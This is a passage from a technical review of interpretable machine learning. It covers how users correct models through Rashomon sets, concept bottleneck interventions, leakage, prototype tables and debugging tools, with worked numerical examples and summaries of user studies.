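Zhong's team cite a 2022 method by Xin and colleagues for exploring the whole set of good sparse decision trees. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a dashboard for browsing sets of models more generally. It shows what share of the candidate models belongs to the set and the three most important features in each model.

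### What the user has to know

To edit a curve by hand, a user has to notice the fault and know the right shape. Even with a physician's help, Wang's team knew only that the asthma curve in the pneumonia model pointed the wrong way, not how high it should be. A user who asks for a curve that only rises needs to know just the direction. A user choosing among finished models only has to recognise an acceptable one, but she can't look through thousands of them, and Zhong and colleagues leave open how to present so many.

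One solution is for a program to learn each user's preferences. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained 92 similarly accurate additive models of bicycle rentals. The models differed in how many features they used, how detailed their curves were and whether some curves had to rise or fall steadily. In an online experiment, 108 people with management experience rated how helpful models were for drawing business conclusions. The program used the ratings to choose a final model for 53 participants and gave the other 55 a random one.

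The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, which the researchers take as evidence that users have distinct needs. But 53 random picks from 92 models would produce about 40 different ones on average, so the count alone is weak evidence. The ratings are better evidence, since they were more consistent for particular settings than coin tosses would be.

The chosen models did not measurably help people. Participants' conclusions scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 with the chosen models and 1.88 with random ones, and both groups found their models about equally useful. Participants rated how helpful the graphs were, not whether the curves were correct, so the experiment does not show whether people can recognise a model with acceptable reasons.

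Language models could help users notice faults. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) had language models read an additive model one graph at a time, point out patterns that contradicted background knowledge, and suggest repairs. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) did similar work with GPT-4, including on the pneumonia model. The asthma example had been published years earlier, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data.

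*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which researchers planted flaws in 24 clinical models. The language model had to find the flaws by querying the models, without seeing inside them. It succeeded in 96% of runs, and a script written for the purpose also found nearly every planted flaw. The language model also reported unexpected relationships that nobody had planted, but only about one in nine of these held in later patients. A user who deleted every surprising pattern would therefore remove mostly false ones, but also some real ones.

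## Correcting the concepts a model detects

A user can read the curves of an additive model because each input, such as age or blood pressure, means something by itself. A single pixel of a photograph does not, so a curve for it would tell her nothing. A concept bottleneck model therefore works out the answer only from the concepts it has detected in the photograph, such as "striped chest":

c = g(x) and y = f(c).

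Here x is the photograph, c is the list of concept values and y is the answer. The detector g is usually a large neural network that people can't interpret, but f can be as simple as a weighted sum. Each concept value is typically between 0 and 1 and is the detector's confidence that the property is present. If a value is wrong, the user can correct it and f recalculates the answer. Researchers call this an intervention.

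### One correction to one bird

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained a model of this kind to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six concepts. A smaller version with three of those concepts and invented weights might use

score = 4 × (striped chest) − 1 × (warm-coloured chest) − 2 × (warm-coloured eyebrow) − 0.5.

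A positive score means a Savannah sparrow and a negative one means a Le Conte's. As with additive models, 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability. Suppose Alice photographs a Savannah sparrow:

1. The detector gives "striped chest" a value of 0.2, "warm-coloured chest" 0.4 and "warm-coloured eyebrow" 0.3. The score is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, so the model answers "Le Conte's" and gives Savannah a probability of only 33%.
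2. The screen shows Alice the answer and the three concepts. She can see stripes on the bird's chest, but the model has marked them as absent.
3. She sets "striped chest" to 1 and leaves the other two values alone.
4. The score becomes 4 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.5. The model now answers "Savannah", with a probability of 92%.

Alice only had to recognise stripes, which is much easier than recognising a Savannah sparrow. But her correction applies only to this photograph. It does not change the detector g, which may well miss the stripes in her next picture of the same bird, and then she would have to correct them again. Repairing the detector requires other methods.

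### The first results

Early models that predicted concepts first were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea and studied what happens when someone corrects the concepts. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The most accurate bottleneck model misidentified 20% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. However, they needed training data labelled with concepts as well as answers.

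How a developer trains f affects how well the model responds to corrections. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. It is then used to correct values, but not to the detector's imperfect ones. In sequential training, f learns from the detector's output. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

(error on the answers) + λ × (error on the concepts).

Independent training gave slightly worse predictions than the other two methods when nobody intervened, but the best predictions when true values replaced all ten knee concepts. With joint training and a λ of only 0.01, replacing the detector's values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse, because the detector had learned to output values that helped f predict the answer but no longer matched the concepts well.

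For the other knee models, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, but a large gain took several corrections. These results are from 2020, and a simulated user made all the corrections. Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species share the same values. They wrote that only careful human studies could establish whether a radiologist and a model would do better together.

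One of their experiments suggests that concepts can improve reason alignment before anyone corrects the model. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background in the training pictures and shuffled the backgrounds in the test pictures. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against several backgrounds in training and its detector is less likely to rely on any of them.

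### Choosing which concept to ask about

Checking 112 concepts could easily take longer than looking the bird up in a field guide, so whether interventions are worth the trouble depends on how many concepts the user has to check. A system can reduce that number by having the user check the most useful concepts first. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing them. One rule picks the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5, where the detector is least certain. Another estimates how much the answer would change for each possible value of a concept, and weights these changes by the detector's probabilities.

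In Alice's case, the uncertainty rule would select the warm-coloured chest, which has a value of 0.4, as the first concept to ask her about. When she says it is absent, the score rises only to −0.3 and the answer is still wrong. The rule based on expected change would start with the stripes. Her reply about them could move the probability of Savannah from 33% to either 92% or 18%, while a reply about the chest colour could move it only to 43% or 21%.

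The simpler uncertainty rule can still work well. On the bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the uncertainty rule chose them. On a collection of skin images, choosing by expected change worked better, though its advantage over random order was smaller. A system can also group related concepts, so that a person names the colour of a wing once instead of answering separate questions about red, black and brown. When Shin and colleagues grouped the bird concepts this way, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and seven with the uncertainty rule, so careful selection saved much less.

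Questions also differ in who can answer them. Anyone can see a pacemaker or a similar device on a chest X-ray, but some other findings require a radiologist. CooP, a method from Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore gives each concept a score:

α × (uncertainty) + β × (expected effect on the answer) − γ × (cost of asking).

The developer tunes the three weights on a separate set of cases. The system then asks about the concept with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until it has used up its question budget for the case. With five questions, CooP improved performance by 5–10% over competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, again with stored labels as the answers. Shin's team also consider a budget shared across a batch of cases, which would let a hospital ask most of its questions about the difficult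 ones.

One edit can also change several concepts if the model encodes how they are related. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) places concepts in a curved space, where a general concept such as "animal" has a cone around it and the concepts inside the cone, such as "dog", are its children. When a user switches off "animal", the model also switches off "dog". In a simulation, this corrected wrong answers in 19% more cases than a model without the hierarchy did. A user who switched off the wrong parent would also switch off all its children.

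### Corrections from stored answers

Simulated users are usually unrealistic because they never misread a concept. The one in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) is also unrealistic because it knows the final answer. In this system, a language model describes each picture in several captions, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. To test what they call human intervention, the researchers took the 20 most frequently misclassified classes in each dataset and added to every caption the phrase that had counted most towards the picture's true class.

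Accuracy rose from 61% to 73% for flowers, from 62% to 75% for everyday objects and animals, and from 42% to 56% for birds. No person took part, and a person could not have made the same edits without already knowing the class. The added phrase did not have to describe anything visible in the picture. The experiment shows that the classifier responds to edits in the expected direction, but it gives little evidence of whether someone looking at a flower could find the right edit. Even with knowledge of the class, the number of errors fell by only a quarter to a third.

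In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) set stricter conditions. They limited how many concepts the simulated user could correct in each case, allowed some corrections to be wrong, and compared the results with those of a black-box network. The task was to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew which concepts mattered. The black-box network was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model with the right seven concepts.

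| Who corrects the concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who is always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model looking at the picture | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

After one question, the model clearly beat the black-box network if the corrections were perfect, and about matched it if they came from the fallible expert. Asking the fallible expert more questions made the model worse. The system asks first about the concepts most likely to change the answer, so her later replies probably replace values that were mostly right already, and one in five of her replies is wrong.

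The language model also judged about 80% of concepts correctly, but its corrections did not help. Its mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting, whether a robot had knees, where it did no better than chance. The usefulness of a user's corrections therefore depends on how well she judges the concepts the detector gets wrong, as well as on her average accuracy.

Correction cannot fix some faults. In another version of the task, the list of concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Even with every listed concept perfectly corrected, the model correctly classified about 77% of the robots with an unlisted shape, compared with 92% of the others. In a third version, a program had labelled the concepts for training, and correcting all of them perfectly lowered accuracy from 72% to 54%. That model had learned to rely on information in the detector's values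 beyond what the concepts' names describe.

An edit to f can also make later corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who sees knees on both types of robot and edits f so that knees cannot count as evidence against one type, although under the true rule they do. The edited model was more accurate before any corrections because the detector could not recognise knees. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight for the unedited model, which ended up more accurate.

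The same benchmark measures whether corrections save any work. Here the model has to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It answers only if it is confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy, and otherwise passes the board to a person. The measure is

work saved = (share of boards the model settles) − (average share of concepts a person checks).

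On clear images, the standard model settled 80% of the boards by itself. When a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, it settled 84% and saved 82% of the work. Checking all 27 concepts raised the share settled to 88% but reduced the work saved to about 75%, a figure that varied widely between runs. The formula counts every check as the same amount of work, so the real saving would depend on how long people take to check each concept.

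### When the user is not sure

If the bird is facing away or a branch is in front of it, Alice may not be able to tell whether the chest is striped. She could enter a probability instead of 0 or 1, since f accepts any value in between. Suppose she says "probably not striped". If the system converts this to a 40% chance of stripes, the score is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the answer is Savannah. If it uses 30% instead, the score is −0.3, and the answer is Le Conte's.

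In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) used bird photographs whose original labellers had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The number that the researchers substituted for "probably" sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. The label also doesn't show which alternatives a person is considering. Someone who marks a beak as "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be certain that it isn't round. Spreading that person's doubt over all the shapes made the corrections much less useful.

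To get more precise answers, the team had 89 people each go through all 28 groups of concepts for two photographs. Participants chose the options they found plausible and dragged a bar for each to show its probability. This produced 4,984 judgements. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, though a few people's were far off. On average, participants set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, often at exactly 0 or 100%.

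When Collins and colleagues entered these judgements into the models as corrections, some fixed wrong answers and others made right answers wrong. Models trained on concepts marked only as present or absent performed poorly when given values in between. Training on uncertain concept labels helped but did not solve the problem, and in simulations too much uncertainty in training made the models worse. The photographs were harder than usual because about half were ones the models typically got wrong, but those are also the cases where human help would be most useful.

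### People working with the models

Participants in that study judged concepts without seeing what the model did with their answers. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people used a model while making their own decisions. In the first, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model detected 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed about 70% of the photographs correctly. In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Some players had an accurate model and others a weaker one. All the dermatology participants and half of the blackjack players could change the concepts the model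 detected by moving a slider for each one.

Only seven of the 12 dermatologists and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders moved them. The dermatologists made 93 changes in total and the players made 243. About half of the dermatologists' changes and a third of the players' looked like attempts to correct a mistake. For the rest, people moved a slider partway or moved the same one repeatedly, apparently to see what the model would do. Only 14 of the dermatologists' changes and 29 of the players' altered the model's answer.

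Participants generally made fewer changes as the sessions went on, but blackjack players kept making about two changes per hand when the model had misidentified the cards. Furby and colleagues conclude that people first explored the model and then, once they understood it, made changes only when necessary. They acknowledge that some of the decline may be due to the novelty wearing off. The evidence for better understanding is indirect, since nobody tested whether participants could predict the model's answers. In a questionnaire about the explanations, dermatologists who had changed concepts gave nearly the same overall score as those who had not (0.68 and 0.67 out of 1).

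Diagnoses did not measurably improve either. Dermatologists who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others. Blackjack players who intervened were not significantly more accurate than the others, but seeing the concepts did help players. With the accurate model, players who saw only its suggested move chose the best move 85% of the time, compared with 91% for those who also saw the concepts. With the weaker model, the figures were 78% and 81%.

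The dermatologists' changes often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnoses. Furby's team suspect that f weighs concepts differently than people do. A dermatologist may correct the sign that matters most to her, only to find that it has little effect on the model's diagnosis. If so, the remaining disagreement is over how the signs in the photograph lead to a diagnosis, and the remedy would be to edit f.

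Both studies were small. One had 12 experts, and the other had 13 players in each blackjack group. Bogani and colleagues also object that sliders are a confusing way to change a yes-or-no concept, and that neither study had a separate group working without a model. Their own two experiments had 705 participants. Each participant classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten birds as Savannah or Le Conte's sparrows. The model was right about eight of the ten, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

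| Participants' accuracy | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer, and being able to change the concepts made almost no further difference. But about 35% of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, their group's accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% of those who saw only the answer. This may be partly because people who choose to intervene are more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding participants who never changed a concept made no difference for the emails.

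They attribute the difference to the tasks. Most people have some experience of judging emails but know little about sparrows, so they had more to gain from help with the birds. The bird concepts were also easier to judge, since anyone can check a photograph for stripes, whereas people may disagree about whether an email puts its reader under time pressure. Participants had to find the mistakes themselves. Although they saw only six concepts on the screen, they changed just 33% of the wrongly detected ones in the sparrow task and 22% in the email task. They also changed 5% and 9% of the correctly detected ones. A simulated user would have corrected every wrong concept it was asked about.

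## Checking and repairing what a concept means

A model can answer correctly even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. When Alice sets "striped chest" to 1, she assumes that the model uses this value to represent stripes. If it doesn't, her correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if the chest is striped.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on whenever exactly one of them is up. A concept bottleneck model looks at photographs of both switches, detects the position of each, and predicts whether the lamp is on. With 1 for up and 0 for down, the rule is

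y = c₁ XOR c₂,

where XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. Now suppose the detector reads both switches backwards:

| True positions | Detected positions | Lamp | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | down, down | off | off |
| up, down | down, up | on | on |
| down, up | up, down | on | on |
| down, down | up, up | off | off |

Every answer is right, so no number of photographs labelled only "on" or "off" can reveal the mistake. A single photograph with a label for one switch would reveal it. But if the detector read both switches backwards only at night, labels for the switches in daytime photographs would miss the mistake too.

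The mistake can cause a wrong prediction when someone intervenes. Suppose the upstairs switch is up, the other is down, and the lamp is on. Alice sees that the model has the upstairs switch as "down" and changes it to "up". The model now has both switches up and predicts that the lamp is off. She would have to correct both switches to restore the right prediction.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the training task has solutions its designer did not foresee. In one of their examples, a network is given three pictures of digits and is trained only to make the first two digits add up to the third. It can do this by reading every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. The car that mistook pedestrians for red lights had learned the same kind of solution.

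### When labelled concepts go wrong

Most concept bottleneck models learn from labelled concepts, which rules out a detector that always gives the opposite of the right answer. But a "has stripes" label records only whether a bird has stripes, not where they appear in the photograph. If most striped birds in the training photographs stand in dry grass and most plain ones sit on branches, a detector that responds to grass will match most of the labels.

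Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, argue that users of an ordinary concept bottleneck model cannot check whether a learned concept matches its intended meaning. They see a score, such as "has stripes: 0.9", but not the evidence behind it. A heat map might show that the model relied on the grass in one photograph, but it explains only that prediction.

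### Leakage

A concept's numerical value can also carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two species both have striped chests, and the detector tends to output 0.9 for the first species and 0.6 for the second. Both numbers are above 0.5, so both count as correct detections of stripes. But a model that computes

score = 10 × (striped chest) − 7.5

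gets 1.5 for the first species and −1.5 for the second, and can tell them apart by a property they share. If Alice sees 0.6 for a bird of the second species, checks the photograph and sets the value to 1, the score rises to 2.5 and the model names the first species. She was right about the stripes, but her correction erased the information the model was using.

Training encourages leakage because it rewards any use of the detector's numbers that improves the answers. This is why one of the robot classifiers described earlier became less accurate when given perfect corrections.

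That result also suggests that a developer can detect leakage by replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values and checking whether accuracy falls. She can also compare the model with one trained on only the true values. In the example, stripes are present in both species, so the true value cannot separate them, and any accuracy above guessing must come from something else. Both tests require concept labels. Rounding every predicted value to 0 or 1 requires no labels, but a fall in accuracy is then harder to interpret, because 0.6 may also reflect uncertainty about a partly hidden chest.

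Colamonaco's team use rounded values in their own model to avoid leakage. A detector could still separate the two species by marking stripes as absent in one of them, but a user could spot this error.

### Tying concepts to stored examples

In a Prototype-Grounded Concept Model, the model detects concepts by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, or prototypes:

1. A separate program cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair and nose in a portrait, and masks everything else.
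2. A neural network measures how similar each part is to every stored example. It converts the similarities s into shares that add up to 1, with example j getting exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ).
3. Each example has a list of concepts. The probability that a concept is present in the part is the total share of the examples that list it. (The lists can also contain probabilities, which the model then weights by the shares.)
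4. The model rounds each concept to present or absent and predicts the answer from the concepts alone.

The user can look through all the examples and their concepts in what Colamonaco and colleagues call a concept alignment table. For instance, a model that reads handwritten digits might compare a new 3 with these examples:

| Picture in the table | Listed concept | Share for the new digit |
|---|---|---|
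| A slanted 3 | Digit is 1 | 0.55 |
| A round 3 | Digit is 3 | 0.35 |
| An 8 | Digit is 8 | 0.10 |

The model classifies the new digit as a 1. The first row shows the cause, a picture of a 3 paired with the concept "digit is 1". In this kind of model, "digit is 3" means roughly "looks like one of the examples listed as a 3", so the user can see what a concept means from the rows that list it.

This works only if the pictures fully represent the examples. So halfway through training, the program replaces each example with the most similar image part from the training data. The network also computes its comparisons from the stored picture, so an example cannot contain information that is missing from its picture.

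But a neural network still judges the similarity, and nobody can see how. A user can't tell from one red 3 in the table whether the network compares shapes or colours. They have to infer this from several rows, for example by noticing that the examples of a 3 have different colours. Backgrounds can also remain a problem. In their bird photograph experiment, Colamonaco's team did not cut the pictures into parts, so an example of "has stripes" would include both the bird and the grass.

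### Three repairs

A user who finds the faulty row has three ways to repair it:

- Relabel the example. If she changes "digit is 1" to "digit is 3", the probability that the new digit is a 3 becomes 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90.
- Remove the example. The other two then divide its share in proportion, and the probability of a 3 becomes 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78.
- Add an example. If she adds another 3 that resembles the new digit as closely as the faulty example does, the probability of a 3 becomes 0.90 / 1.55, or about 0.58. The model fills in the concepts for the added picture itself, so she should check that row as well.

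Each repair changes how the model reads all later pictures that resemble the example, whereas an intervention corrects only one picture.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested the first two repairs on pairs of coloured digits, with 30 stored examples. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data, so some examples had the wrong concepts. Removing these examples raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A model trained on correct labels reached 99.2%, so relabelling recovered nearly four-fifths of the lost accuracy.

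The researchers do not report asking outside participants to find the faulty rows. They planted the errors themselves, and these were easy to see, such as a picture of a 4 labelled as an 8. The experiment tested wrong labels, not a detector that responds to the background. It shows that repairs to the table carry over to the model, but not how reliably people would notice subtler faults. The researchers' only evidence that people can check meanings by reading the table is a set of sample rows.

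Storing examples had little effect on accuracy. Concept accuracy was 90.0% on the bird photographs, against 89.9% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and 78.5% against 81.3% on portraits of celebrities. The bigger drawback is that the user has to read the table. The portrait model had 120 examples and the bird model had 350. If the bird model used the same 112 concepts as Koh's team, its table would have 39,200 entries. Using fewer examples would make the table easier to check, but it lowered accuracy in tests on pictures of simple objects.

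The table can also help a user correct several concepts in a picture at once. When she corrects one, the model can ignore every stored example that contradicts her, which may correct others too. In simulations on the birds, whose concepts often occur together, this worked much better than ordinary interventions, but on the portraits it worked worse. Colamonaco and colleagues warn that one correction can also wrongly change other concepts.

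### Rejecting parts of images

Earlier models stored examples without naming concepts. A part-prototype network, for example, identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of known birds. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, observe that a confound can affect such a network's answer only if it matches a stored example. Users can therefore find confounds by looking through the examples.

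Their tool, ProtoPDebug, shows each example alongside the training pictures that match it most strongly, with the matching area highlighted. The user marks patches that the network should forget and, if she wishes, patches it should remember. She can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them, since snow may be a good sign of winter but a bad sign of a wolf. The tool then retrains the network to minimise

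usual loss + λ₁ × (strongest match with a forbidden patch) − λ₂ × (weakest match with a patch to remember),

where both matches are averages over the classes. A user who marks pixels in a heat map corrects one picture at a time, but a forbidden patch counts wherever something similar appears. In a test with coloured squares planted in the photographs of three bird species, three forbidden patches were enough to match a network trained without squares. An older method that penalised marked pixels did not get that far even with marks on every training picture.

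A later version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* tested corrections from people without special knowledge on five bird species whose natural backgrounds were especially misleading. In each round, ten new participants judged whether each highlighted patch showed part of the bird or only background. They took six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. The tool forbade a patch if 80% of them called it background. After the first round of corrections, the network began to rely on the sea, but after the second, no confounds that participants could see remained. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and a measure of how precisely the examples focused on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

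The team also tested the tool on chest X-rays, where F1 for detecting COVID-19 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Members of their own lab gave the feedback, so the result is weak evidence of how well radiologists would do with the tool.

The participants' task was easy because they judged only where a patch was. They would accept a patch on the bird's chest whether the network was responding to the chest's stripes or its colour. ProtoPDebug can therefore improve reason alignment, but its examples have no concept names whose meaning a user could check.

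### Faster removal, with a veto

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after each round, and its penalty does not guarantee that a rejected example stops influencing the answer. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by adapting the search for good additive models described earlier. The method keeps the network and its examples fixed and varies only how much each example counts towards the answer. The sets of weights that keep the training loss low form approximately an ellipsoid. To remove an example, the program keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid where that example's weight is zero. That slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can remove more examples in the same way.

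Thirty-one online participants used the program on a network that identifies 200 bird species. The researchers had added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of those species. The participants removed an average of 80.8 examples that depended on the squares in 33.6 minutes, or about 25 seconds per example. Computing took 2.1 of those minutes, compared with 93.7 minutes for ProtoPDebug to make the same removals. Accuracy on other photographs fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The study shows that people can remove unwanted examples quickly, but it does not show that the model's answers improved.

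The program blocks the removal of an example if no set of weights without it keeps the loss low. In a model of skin lesions, the researchers judged that ten of the 21 examples either were unrelated to the lesion or duplicated another example. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program blocked the removal of the tenth. When they removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

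Donnelly and colleagues see the refusal as protection against unreasonable requests, but it can also block reasonable ones. If a model depends on a confound that predicts the answer in both the training and test data, removing the confound would lower accuracy even if the user was right to object. This happened when Schramowski's team stopped their network from using the gel around the leaves. The refusal shows that the model's accuracy on these data depends on the example, and the user still has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable.

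*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* applies a similar idea to named concepts. Experts remove the concepts they do not want, and the CBDebug method converts their choices into extra labels for the training cases. Retraining with these labels makes the model rely less on the unwanted concepts but does not correct their meaning.

### Feedback in terms of concepts

Users can also tell a model which kinds of concept to ignore. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, describe a network trained to recognise scenes containing a large cube and a large cylinder. All the large cubes in its training pictures are grey, so the network learns to require a grey one. A heat map does not reveal this, as with the colour of the wolves' coats.

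Their model first describes each object by its shape, size, colour and material, then classifies the scene from these descriptions. The explanation shows which properties mattered, so the user can reply "never focus on the color". She can apply this to one picture, one class or all the data, and a training penalty then discourages the model from using colour. This lets her give one general statement instead of marking many pictures. But it relies on the model's colour detector responding to colour. If the detector responded to shininess instead, the user would have ruled out the wrong property.

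In *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021), the user also checks what the concepts mean. The model learns from pairs of pictures that share a property, such as two blue objects, without being told any colour names. It then draws a typical picture for each concept, and the user decides whether the picture matches a concept of her own. If it does not, she can tell the model never to detect that concept, or list pictures in which it should detect a different one. She can also assign a new concept to an unused place in the model. The experiments used simple coloured shapes and a simulated user, which lacks the uncertainty a person might have about whether turquoise counts as blue.

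### Concepts that users define themselves

When a model's inputs are meaningful to users, they can define concepts from those inputs without using pictures. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020), users build concepts from the entries in medical records. Each concept is a list of entries and is present if a patient's record contains at least one of them. For "anxiety", a clinician might start the list with the diagnosis "generalized anxiety". The program then suggests other entries, such as the drug lorazepam, and the clinician accepts or rejects each one.

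The program finds the 5% of entries that would most improve the model's predictions if she accepted them. Among these, it proposes the entry she seems most likely to accept, based on whether it occurs in the same records as entries she has already accepted. Ranking by prediction alone could produce many useless questions. For example, insomnia might predict the same treatment as anxiety, but a clinician would not accept it as part of what "anxiety" means.

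Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on restaurant reviews and on the records of patients with depression, with ten proposals per concept. They measured how often the learned concepts agreed with definitions they had written in advance, consulting a psychiatrist on the medical ones. Agreement was 71% for the reviews and 78% for the records, compared with 61% and 60% for a method that asked users to label cases. The final predictions were less accurate than those of a black-box model, at 78% against 94% on the reviews and 61% against 67% on the records.

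These concepts are unusually easy to check, because the list is the whole definition. But an accepted entry can still distort the concept. Doctors also prescribe lorazepam for seizures, so adding it to the list would mark some patients without anxiety as anxious. The simulated user accepted every entry in the prepared definition and no others. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real people would answer, and whether they would accept entries that seem right but make the concept worse.

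### How far examples can fix a meaning

When a concept has no written definition, users can compare its meaning with their own only through examples. Barbiero and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a name together with all the objects it applies to. A translation between the model's concept and the user's is sound, meaning the two match completely, if both names apply to the same objects.

Suppose Alice checks a detector for "red" on pictures of a red digit 1 and a blue digit 2, and it gets both right. It may be detecting either the color red or the digit 1. She could find out which by testing it on a picture of a red apple, but not by testing it on more pictures of red 1s.

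Checking more cases reveals only the differences that occur among them. If a detector disagrees with Alice on 5% of a collection, 20 pictures drawn at random have a 64% chance of including a disagreement, and 60 pictures have a 95% chance. If the disagreements occur only in snow and the collection contains no snow, checking more of its pictures will not reveal them. Barbiero and colleagues also note that agreement on training samples does not guarantee agreement on new ones.

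They prove that concepts can greatly reduce the amount of checking under certain conditions, including a sound translation. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so Alice could completely check the step from concepts to answer. The theorem also assumes that the detector uses "striped" as she does, but this check doesn't test that assumption.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe alignment as calculating how probable each possible setting of the detector is, given the user's concept labels. Labels can help decide only between settings that predict different labels. In the staircase example, labelling the lamp "on" or "off" does not change how probable the correct detector and the backwards one are. Labelling one switch rules out a detector that is always backwards, but not one that is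 backwards only at night.

The 2026 paper also states that concept bottleneck models satisfy its condition on meaning by construction, because they have to use the user's concepts. Colamonaco and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, argue that even labelled concepts are not guaranteed to have the intended meaning. Their position fits the definition better, because using a person's word for a concept does not ensure that the word applies to the same objects, as the detector that responds to grass shows. Marra and colleagues make a similar point about logical rules, which reduce the number of possible interpretations but may still leave several. They add that concept labels produced by another AI model save work but can pass on that model's errors about what the concepts mean.

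Users may also disagree about what a concept means. Stammer and colleagues describe concepts as subjective and liable to change, since one task may need finer distinctions than another. People rarely disagree about whether a digit is a 3, but they may disagree about concepts such as "pointy nose", which Colamonaco's experiments used for portraits. If one user relabeled an example that another considered correct, the model, which has a single table, would move closer to the first user's meaning and further from the second's. A separate table for each user would avoid the conflict, but "pointy nose" would then mean different things in different people's explanations.

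## What feedback asks of users and how it changes their judgement

A user who drags a bar in EluciDebug or corrects a concept can give only the kinds of feedback that the designers built in. Two studies instead let people comment freely on a model's explanations.

### What people say when they can say anything

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues describe the study with paper mock-ups of an email classifier. They gave 13 students without a computer science background printed emails, pens and a large table. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had filed them in four folders. Each printout showed the folder a program had predicted and one of three kinds of explanation: the rule that applied, up to five words that counted for the prediction and up to five that counted against it, or the most similar earlier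 email.

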